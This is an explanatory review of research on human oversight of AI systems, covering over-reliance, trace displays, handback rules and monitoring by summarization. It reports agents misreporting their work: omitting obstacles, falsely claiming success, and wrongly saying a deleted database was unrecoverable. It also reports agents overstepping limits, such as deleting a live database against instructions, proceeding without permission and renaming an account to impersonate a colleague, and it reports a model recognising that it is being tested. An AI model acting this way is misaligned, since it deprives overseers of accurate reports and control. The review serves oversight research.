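Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the dashboard condensed its ratings. For the first job, participants who saw one overall score per applicant spent 106 seconds on the overview page, while those who saw three separate ratings spent 181. One number takes less time to read than three, and the two groups checked the applicants' pages equally and chose equally well. The results therefore give little support to the researchers' recommendation to avoid highly aggregated scores.

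Encountering an aid's errors may reduce over-reliance more than reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on industrial process control in which people who had seen an aid fail during training relied on it less afterwards. They suggest building occasional errors into a system, much like the planted errors in the contracting model, and pointing out the ones people miss. This could also help if the attentional account is right, because errors would be less rare.

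### Workload, expertise and explanations

The participants in that experiment had one task and up to ten minutes for each job. Overseers usually have less time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. A warning is of little use to an overseer who doesn't have time to act on it.

Expertise should make a check quicker and more likely to reveal an error, and the hotline staff's experience probably helped them in this way. But expertise can also make people more confident in their own judgement. Kupfer and colleagues note that this confidence lowers reliance on an AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

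Explanations could in principle help anyone check an AI's answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table counts only the first diagnosis on each list. It gives a range where the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

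| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed it when wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists being better able to judge whether GPT-4 was right. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the ranked list, but about as many as those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, so the reasoning did not clearly help them catch errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and radiologists accepted more of those correct diagnoses.

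The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this restriction excluded many of the cases where AI support mattered most.

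The ranked list looks like the most dangerous format, since radiologists usually followed its first diagnosis even when that diagnosis was wrong. A list of five may seem complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth diagnosis. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always on the same ones, so the errors in the lists may have been more plausible.

Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of 74 studies, found that people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants got both explanations and feedback, but tended to do worse than the better of the two when participants got explanations without feedback. The studies also differed in other ways, so the pattern should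 be tested in an experiment before anyone relies on it. An overseer of AI agents would rarely get such feedback.

### Rejecting good advice

Overseers can do as much damage by distrusting correct outputs as by trusting wrong ones. In the Kenyan clinics, staff disregarded helpful advice in 362 consultations, more than five times as many as those in which harmful advice reached the record. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians in a parallel study lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit local conditions, so earlier bad advice may have led staff to ignore good advice later.

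Of their 20 cases, the radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis in 1.2 on average and went against a right one in between 1.0 and 1.5, so they made the two mistakes about equally often. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

In the experiment with two suggestions, Xu and colleagues counted 20 questions on which most people failed to choose the right answer even though the model had suggested it, and 15 on which wrong suggestions misled them. The researchers classify the 20 as under-reliance. But people tended to favour the model's first suggestion over its second, so some may have trusted the model too much and picked its wrong suggestion instead of its right one.

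Reviews of earlier experiments reached similar conclusions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 article on matching faces, found that people with AI help had not beaten the AI alone in any of the studies it reviewed. By this strict standard, the radiologists with step-by-step reasoning would count as a failure because they did worse than GPT-4, even though they did much better than those without AI.

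As AI gets better, people have fewer chances to improve on its answers. Xu and colleagues combined human and AI answers to a set of questions. The model was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of the full set. The best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

These averages count every error equally. An overseer who wrongly reverses three small refunds and stops one mass deletion of customer accounts lowers the average accuracy of the day's decisions but leaves the company much better off.

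## How well do people understand an AI agent's work from its own reports?

When a model summarises a patient's chart, it works from notes that doctors and nurses wrote, but an AI agent usually reports on its own work. If the agent misjudges something, its report can repeat the error, and an overseer who compares the report with the agent's earlier notes may find no discrepancy.

The source record of an agent's run includes material from outside the agent, such as a screenshot of a web page or the login dates in a customer database, and the agent's own text about what it planned, did and found. The outside material is better evidence because the agent's misjudgements don't alter it. But overseers usually see a trace, which is a displayed record of the agent's plans, actions and stated reasons, and much of that is the agent's own text.

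### From the plan to the final report

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system with a web-browsing agent, shows the agent's work in a typical set of layers. The user first sees a plan, which she can edit. As the agent works, the display adds a line of text for each action, often with a link to a screenshot, and short summaries of groups of actions. The agent's answer appears at the end. In a display like this, the run that deleted active customers' accounts might look like this.

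| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Plan | Check that the accounts are inactive, then delete them |
| Actions | Opened 5 accounts. Ran the deletion on 212 accounts |
| Interim summary | Checked account status and deleted inactive accounts |
| Final report | Removed 212 inactive accounts, no errors |

Only the list of actions shows that the agent checked five of the 212 accounts. The plan makes this harder to notice, because an overseer who approved it expects a check, and the interim summary seems to confirm that the check took place. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

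The agent's list of actions can also be wrong, and reading the agent's text won't reveal the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used Magentic-UI to order a Hawaiian pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant read the log, which listed three items as added, and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

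In long runs, the agent may not have the full log when it writes its report. To stay within the model's text limit, many agents periodically replace the earlier part of a session with a summary, which is called compaction. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes that carry over from one stretch of work to the next, which should reduce the loss. Without such notes, a final report can be a summary of summaries even before another model condenses it.

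### Catching a web agent's mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in Magentic-UI's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as people with several agents might. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the pizza order went wrong in one of nine and a search for tuna appetisers in five of ten. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

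In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The figure of ten out of 12 therefore measures the joint performance of the person and the agent, and some of those failures happened after the person had spotted a problem. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

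Participants found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else. The researchers therefore designed three shorter displays for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A written explanation of the answer had underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Participants in the second study, eight of whom had also been in the first, judged whether the agent's finished answer was correct and could open the full trace at any time.

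| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with linked citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The scores in the first column represent nine, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, which is too few for a clear ranking. Each display also had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the flowchart may have done badly just because its two errors were harder to spot. People using the specification took the longest and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from this extra reading.

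The participants' explanations give a better reason to distrust flowcharts. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps seemed logical. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the ticket page and then calculated the saving. Both steps are sensible, but the agent may have taken the wrong price from the page. One participant said the flowchart would expose an error only if a whole step rested on a wrong assumption. Another preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other displays conveyed unjustified confidence.

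For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the ordinary trace. The specification marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces.

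| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they don't seem to have caught more of them. The published averages work out to 11 missed errors out of 24 with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people with the ordinary trace had rejected.

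The effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident if it was right than if it was wrong, so a company could have sent the answers they were less sure of to a second reviewer. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. The size of the effect is very uncertain because these averages come from only 11 missed errors per display. The confidence interval for the gain in speed also includes zero.

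The design of the new interface probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, participants saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks raised confidence. If an independent checker had filled in the specification from the websites, it might have worked better, but nobody has compared the two approaches. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have evened out accuracy between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

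### Code that passes its checks

People overseeing a coding agent have an advantage over those overseeing a web agent, because they can run the code and see what it does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people use this advantage. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

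Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all. The researchers traced how far participants got in each one.

| Where the 43 failures occurred | Tasks |
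|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In the 23 person-and-task pairs in the second row, people spent time on checks that were unlikely to reveal the defect. In the cost-benefit rule for checking, they incurred the cost c, but d, the probability that a check reveals the error, was close to zero.

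A common check was to ask the agent, in general terms, whether its code was right, but the answer comes from the same agent that wrote the code. For example, an agent that overlooked refunds when writing the code could easily overlook them again when reviewing it, although a specific question about refunds might get a useful answer.

Participants' ratings of their thoroughness were more informative than their ratings of their confidence. On average, they rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work at 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not. Perhaps people remember what they did better than they can judge whether it was enough. An employer who judged participants by their activity would have been misled, because those who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, presumably reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Skill in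 Python also helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%.

People fixed one of the planted defects 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time. A different selection of tasks could have given almost any result in between, so the 39% figure is not a general rate.

The order of the tasks in the study seemed to affect whether participants fixed silent defects. They fixed the defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A failure may make people alert, and a single success may make them relax again. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive because the 11 tasks came from only six people.

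The 9% figure is also oddly low. Participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if the failure had made them more alert only temporarily, they should have returned to about that rate. A success after a failure might make people less careful than they were at the start, perhaps because they conclude that the problem is over. More probably, some of the gap is due to chance.

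### Obstacles that agents leave out

The planted defects were mistakes in completed work. An agent can also run into an obstacle, work around it or give up on part of the task, and not mention this in its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report, found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, although they performed about as well on most alignment evaluations. This finding comes from the card's overview, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card also has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

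An overseer can find a wrong calculation more easily than an obstacle the agent didn't mention. Suppose an agent has to add up the refunds in three monthly files, but one is missing, and it reports the total for the other two without mentioning the missing file. The overseer could check the sum twice and find nothing wrong. In the third Magentic-UI study, nine of the 12 participants checked calculations and other parts of the work that were easy to judge right or wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often did this while missing an error elsewhere. The estimated youth price at the aquarium was the same kind of problem, because the calculation could be right even though one of its numbers was a guess.

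An overseer is equally misinformed whether the model intended to mislead, as the word "deception" suggests, or merely treated the missing file as unimportant. The distinction matters more to developers, because a model that doesn't recognise an obstacle as relevant may need clearer instructions, while one that has learned to make its work look finished may need different training.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, partly because of how the model reported its own work. In tests, it had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done, and it had also gone ahead with work without asking for permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Tests like these may understate the problem in ordinary use, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when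 it was being tested, a finding quoted by thezvi.

Papers written by research agents have similar problems. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites two relevant studies. In one, by Kim and colleagues, most papers that leading agents wrote on open problems contained results that did not trace back to the agents' logs. In the other, by Luo and colleagues, auditors often had difficulty detecting failures from the finished paper alone and did much better with the full trace and the code. These results favour checking the source record over reading the report more carefully, but this requires someone with the time to do it.

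### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents, as companies now design and deploy them, wear down the abilities that oversight depends on. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer", and argue that it affects attention in the short term and skill in the long term.

The user of an agent often wants to get a task done but also has to approve the agent's actions along the way. After many requests, nearly all of them harmless, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. If each of the 1,000 daily runs asked the overseer for approval three times, she would have less than ten seconds per request in an eight-hour day without breaks, which leaves no time to open a record. If ten of the 3,000 requests were harmful, she could approve all of them and still be right 99.7% of the time.

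The long-term part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill to judge its work. They also describe a possible feedback loop, which starts when tired overseers approve reports that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers train on those approvals as signs of success, the next model will produce more reports of that kind, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

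The studies of Magentic-UI and of silent defects support the view that people oversee agents poorly with current tools. They don't show that overseeing agents makes people worse over time, because each participant took part for only a session or two. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for lasting damage comes from people's own reports, or from people who used AI for other purposes, such as writing essays. The feedback loop they describe is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not measured it.

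Two results from the programming experiment point mildly the other way. People who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did. After participants saw how their first three solutions turned out, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice with feedback may improve oversight, at least in the short term, but overseers of agents rarely get such feedback.

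One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or can lead a person to settle on an opinion too early, and that no interface relieves an overseer's fatigue. The third Magentic-UI study is good evidence for this reply, since a carefully designed interface made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

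They conclude that developers and employers should take on more of the burden, through measures such as breaks, task rotation and planted errors. Passi and Singh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They found that to intervene in time, a user must already know enough about the system, see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure.

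### When there is too much to read

One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do, so overseers have to rely on summaries. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Anthropic, February 2025). They write that human review of the traffic that automated classifiers have not flagged is impractical at the scale of modern AI and raises privacy concerns.

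The two positions are closer than they look. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and reviewing related actions in batches, and don't ask people to read everything. They would presumably object if an overseer approved a summary without being able to judge it. Much therefore depends on who writes the summary and what material it is based on. Anthropic's method at least uses a separate model that reads the original material as well as the agent's final report.

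Anthropic developed the method for its computer use feature, with which Claude operates a computer on a user's behalf. The aim was to catch users who misuse it, for example to run a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A single click on a website looks harmless, so a system that examines one interaction at a time would miss the pattern. The method has three steps:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent and any real-world outcomes.
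2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with citations to representative interactions.
3. The report includes a rating of potential harm, which decides whether a person looks at it.

A human reviewer starts with the report. If she agrees there may be a violation, she reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a useful safeguard because the model chose the citations and could have chosen ones that fit its conclusion. The prompt also includes an instruction to flag harmful behaviour that is not on the list, and the model flagged such behaviour when it found attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

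Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. Both figures include summaries with minor faults. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, and current models may do better.

Even a low error rate in summaries can matter much more for a problem that occurs once than for one that recurs across many interactions. If a report draws on 300 summaries and 4% of them are not accurate enough, 12 are flawed. Those 12 would hardly matter for detecting a click farm that appears in all 300 interactions. But if an agent deletes active customers' accounts in a single run, and the summary of that run is one of the 12, the report may not mention the deletion, and nothing else in the report would reveal it. The method is therefore better suited to finding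 patterns of misuse than to finding one serious mistake by an agent.

This review also tests the summaries more thoroughly for false alarms than for misses, because reviewers read the random sample only after they have agreed that a report looks suspicious. Sumers and colleagues measured how many harmful cases the system caught, but only against human judgements that began with the same reports. As with unflagged runs, finding the misses would require a random sample from users whose reports looked innocent.

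Developers have since extended monitoring from users to the agents themselves. By the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was monitoring its models' entire runs during internal development and use, including their written reasoning. This covers far more than a final report, although the model writes the reasoning as well as the report.

The X-ray experiments by Luthra and colleagues show how a team can use a complete record afterwards. A scientist directed a group of Claude-based agents through more than 50 hours of nanoparticle measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and the system kept every message they exchanged. An audit agent then used the messages to reconstruct who had proposed, decided or corrected each step. Two models labelled every message without seeing the sender, and at least two of three further checks had to agree on each link between steps. Between 59% and 68% of error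 corrections involved more than one participant, so a final report by a single agent could easily have given an incomplete account of what went wrong and who noticed.

The audit used an Anthropic model to judge the work of agents that ran on Anthropic's software, and the two might share blind spots. The researchers therefore had human annotators and two OpenAI models label samples independently. The audit also linked decisions to the resulting code changes, with the old and new text side by side, so that reports could be checked against the code itself.

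## When should control pass back to the human?

An audit can explain why a run went wrong, but to prevent the loss, someone has to take over while the agent is still working. A handback, the return of control from an AI system to a human, may come too late to help. It also takes the human's time, so an agent that handed back control at every doubt would be of little use.

### A rule for handing back

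Let p be the probability that the AI's next step is wrong, L the loss if it is, q the probability that the human fails to prevent that loss, and h the cost of involving her. Handing back is worthwhile if

p × L × (1 − q) > h

Suppose an agent is about to change a customer database. The change has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong change would cost $1,000, and involving the overseer costs $5. If she would prevent half of such losses, handing control back to her saves 0.02 × $1,000 × 0.5 = $10 on average, so the agent should do it. If the warning comes so late that she would prevent only 10% of them, handing control back saves $2 on average, less than the $5 it costs.

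Even then, letting the agent continue may be a mistake. If it can stop safely, a pause gives the overseer time to work out what is going on. Suppose the pause costs $2 and brings her failure rate back down to 50%. The expected total is then $17: $10 in remaining losses, $5 for her involvement and $2 for the delay. Letting the agent continue costs $20, and a rushed handback costs $23. The right length for the pause depends on how quickly people regain their understanding of a situation. Some actions have no safe stopping point. For example, a half-finished database change can be worse than one that is wrong but complete.

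The rule is the same as the one for checking a finished output, except that 1 − q replaces the probability that a check reveals the error. But here the overseer has to notice the error, decide what to do and do it in time.

The rule leaves out her own mistakes. If she introduces an equally costly error into 1% of the changes the agent would have got right, the expected loss rises by 0.98 × 0.01 × 1,000 = $9.80, which cancels nearly all of the $10 benefit.

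The value of h also varies with workload. An overseer with time for 80 records gives up reviewing one of them for each handback, so h rises on a busy day. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) deals with this by fixing a budget for human review. The system decides the cases above an upper confidence threshold and below a lower one, and people review the cases in between. The framework sets both thresholds so that the expected number of human reviews fits the budget. It assumes that reviewers correctly identify every negative case they receive. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also counts the loss that remains after human review, including reviewers' errors, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure that loss.

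### What prompts a handback

Nobody knows p, L and q exactly, so systems use proxies for them as triggers. All of the common triggers could have failed in the run that deleted active customers' accounts.

| Trigger | How it could have failed in the deletion run |
|---|---|
| Low model confidence | The agent was sure that the accounts were inactive |
| High stakes | The company had classed account clean-ups as routine |
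| Irreversible action | The agent wrongly assumed that there was a backup |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The task looked like many earlier deletions |
| Conflicting evidence | The agent never opened the accounts with recent logins |
| The overseer's own request | The interim summary reported that the agent had checked the accounts |

The agent often estimates p itself, and its estimate can be far too optimistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Agents tended to be better at telling likely successes from likely failures before starting a task than after finishing it, though the differences were not always significant. Perhaps an agent that has just done the work finds its own reasoning convincing. Asking agents to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated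 estimates.

Even a small bias can be expensive when the stakes are high. In the model of *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent should ask a person when its chance of being right is below a threshold that depends on the cost of human labour and the cost of an error. If the person is always right, and the costs are $5 and $1,000 as before, the threshold is 99.5%. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by one percentage point will not ask until its true chance falls below 98.5%. At that point, the expected loss from acting without asking is $15, three times the cost of asking.

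It is also unclear what an agent's confidence should refer to. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state, at each step, the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, because long tasks have many valid paths and it is hard to say whether a single step was correct. This works when only the final result matters. But an agent could send a refund to the wrong customer and still complete the rest of its task, so a high chance of eventual success would be a poor reason to let the refund go through.

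Triggers for high-stakes and irreversible actions can work even if the agent is overconfident. A company can require approval for every deletion, whatever the agent believes about it. But it is hard to decide which actions to list. A long list leads to approval fatigue, while a short one misses actions that only turn out to be serious in context. Few companies would think to list renaming an account, for example. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

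An agent can also be wrong about what can be undone. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An overseer who believed this would not have tried to restore the data, so the false report raised q as well.

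Engineers often prepare for unfamiliar conditions by setting limits in advance. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the examples of automatic flight guidance, which has specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions for its use, and medical infusion pumps, which have set dose ranges and flow rates. Such limits require a well-understood system and a narrow range of uses. An agent that handles both refunds and database changes has no obvious equivalent of an altitude limit. Manheim and Homewood also point out that some systems act too fast for a person to intervene, or in ways that people do not understand well enough. In those cases q is close to 1, and a handback achieves little whatever triggers it.

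Conflicting evidence looks like a more promising trigger for returning control to the human. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on public benchmark questions. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. A separate model that read the unused evidence might therefore have had time to alert a human.

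The sample included only failed runs, so the number of false alarms such a model would raise is unknown. Successful runs may also contain many observations that seem to contradict something. The annotator was an AI model, Claude, which rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs.

The remaining trigger is the overseer's own request. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. They may have learned where the agent tends to go wrong. But users need to see signs of trouble to interrupt at the right moment, and a summary can hide those signs. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes an agent that reported "Pipeline is in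 strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline it was supposed to improve on. Someone who read only the agent's messages would have had no reason to step in.

An overseer's request and an agent's low confidence can each return control to the human, but the same misjudgement can prevent both. If each safeguard independently missed 20% of serious errors, together they would miss 4%. If the agent's overconfidence also makes its reports reassuring, both will tend to fail on the same runs, and together they could miss close to 20%.

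### Learning to defer

People have to write most of these triggers in advance, but a system can also learn from data when to pass a case on. In the older approach, known as rejection learning, a model receives a fixed penalty each time it declines to answer, so it declines whenever its confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores who gets the case next. Suppose a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment and has low confidence in these cases. Rejection learning would lead it to pass them to a doctor, even one who is worse at recognising them. If the doctor is worse, the model should answer itself.

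They called their alternative learning to defer. The loss for each case is

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss)

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it answers. Training minimises the total over all cases, so the model learns where the person does better. Madras and colleagues proved that if the person's loss is the same on every case, this is equivalent to rejection learning. Real people are better at some cases than others, and may be biased against some groups, in which case the model should defer less often for those groups. The experiments used simulated decision-makers, because real decision data were hard to obtain.

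Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad and asking is free. The system should defer on a case x if

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

Mozannar and Sontag show that deferral can work poorly if developers train the model as usual and only then compare its estimated probability of being right with the expert's. In their example, the expert is perfect on a majority group of cases, and the model is too simple to handle both the majority and the minority. If the model trains on everything, it fits neither group well, but if it learns when to defer while it learns to answer, it can leave the majority to the expert and specialise in the minority. This problem should be smaller for large models, which can handle more kinds of cases, but even they may lack information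 that the expert has.

They solve this by adding "defer" to the model's possible answers and, in training, rewarding the model for choosing it whenever the expert was right. Suppose two diagnoses have true probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the expert is right in 80% of such cases. A perfectly trained model then gives the two diagnoses and "defer" weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, each divided by 1.8 so that they add up to 1. "Defer" gets 44% and the more likely diagnosis gets 39%, so the case goes to the expert.

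*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the cost of asking in a rule for when a junior language model should pass its work to a more reliable senior. At the last step, the junior should escalate if the senior's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of escalation divided by the loss from an error. If escalating costs $5 and an error costs $1,000, that margin is half a percentage point, so an agent with a 2% chance of error should hand over only to someone whose chance of error is below 1.5%. Earlier in a task, the junior should escalate more readily, because escalating also saves the cost of its remaining steps.

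More recent work considers busy experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that defer to overloaded experts, and Yan and colleagues cite a model in which reviews queue up and feedback arrives late. If every hard case goes to the same specialist, the delay can do more harm than an occasional wrong answer from the language model.

These methods need examples of the expert's decisions, and her performance may change once the system is in use. If she used to see every kind of case and now sees only the hardest, her past accuracy is a poor predictor of how well she will do. Most of the methods also make only one decision per case about whether to hand over control. In an agent's run, that decision comes up at every step, and the overseer's chance of success depends on how well she has followed the run so far.

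### How much review a reliability target requires

Many companies buy an AI system they cannot retrain, so they can only choose which outputs to release without review. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied systems in which one model proposes an answer and another scores it, with several attempts allowed. A high score does not guarantee a good answer, and extra attempts may give a wrong answer more chances to pass. Experts therefore judge a sample of the answers that passed, and the company uses a rule for releasing answers only if a statistical test gives strong evidence that the rule's error rate is below the company's limit. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a single rule's error rate is below 5%, experts would need to see 59 answers in a row without an error.

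On questions about financial reports, the share of answers that the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as it collected more expert judgements. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, under the limit of 5%. Simpler rules that released answers after consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Even in the best case, about three quarters of the questions still went to a person.

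Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, asked how much human review different agents need to reach the same target. The agents answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 systems judged 750 cases and stated its confidence, and cases below a confidence threshold went to human review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

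R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a the accuracy on those cases, and a_h the accuracy of human review. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to human review for a 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
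| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

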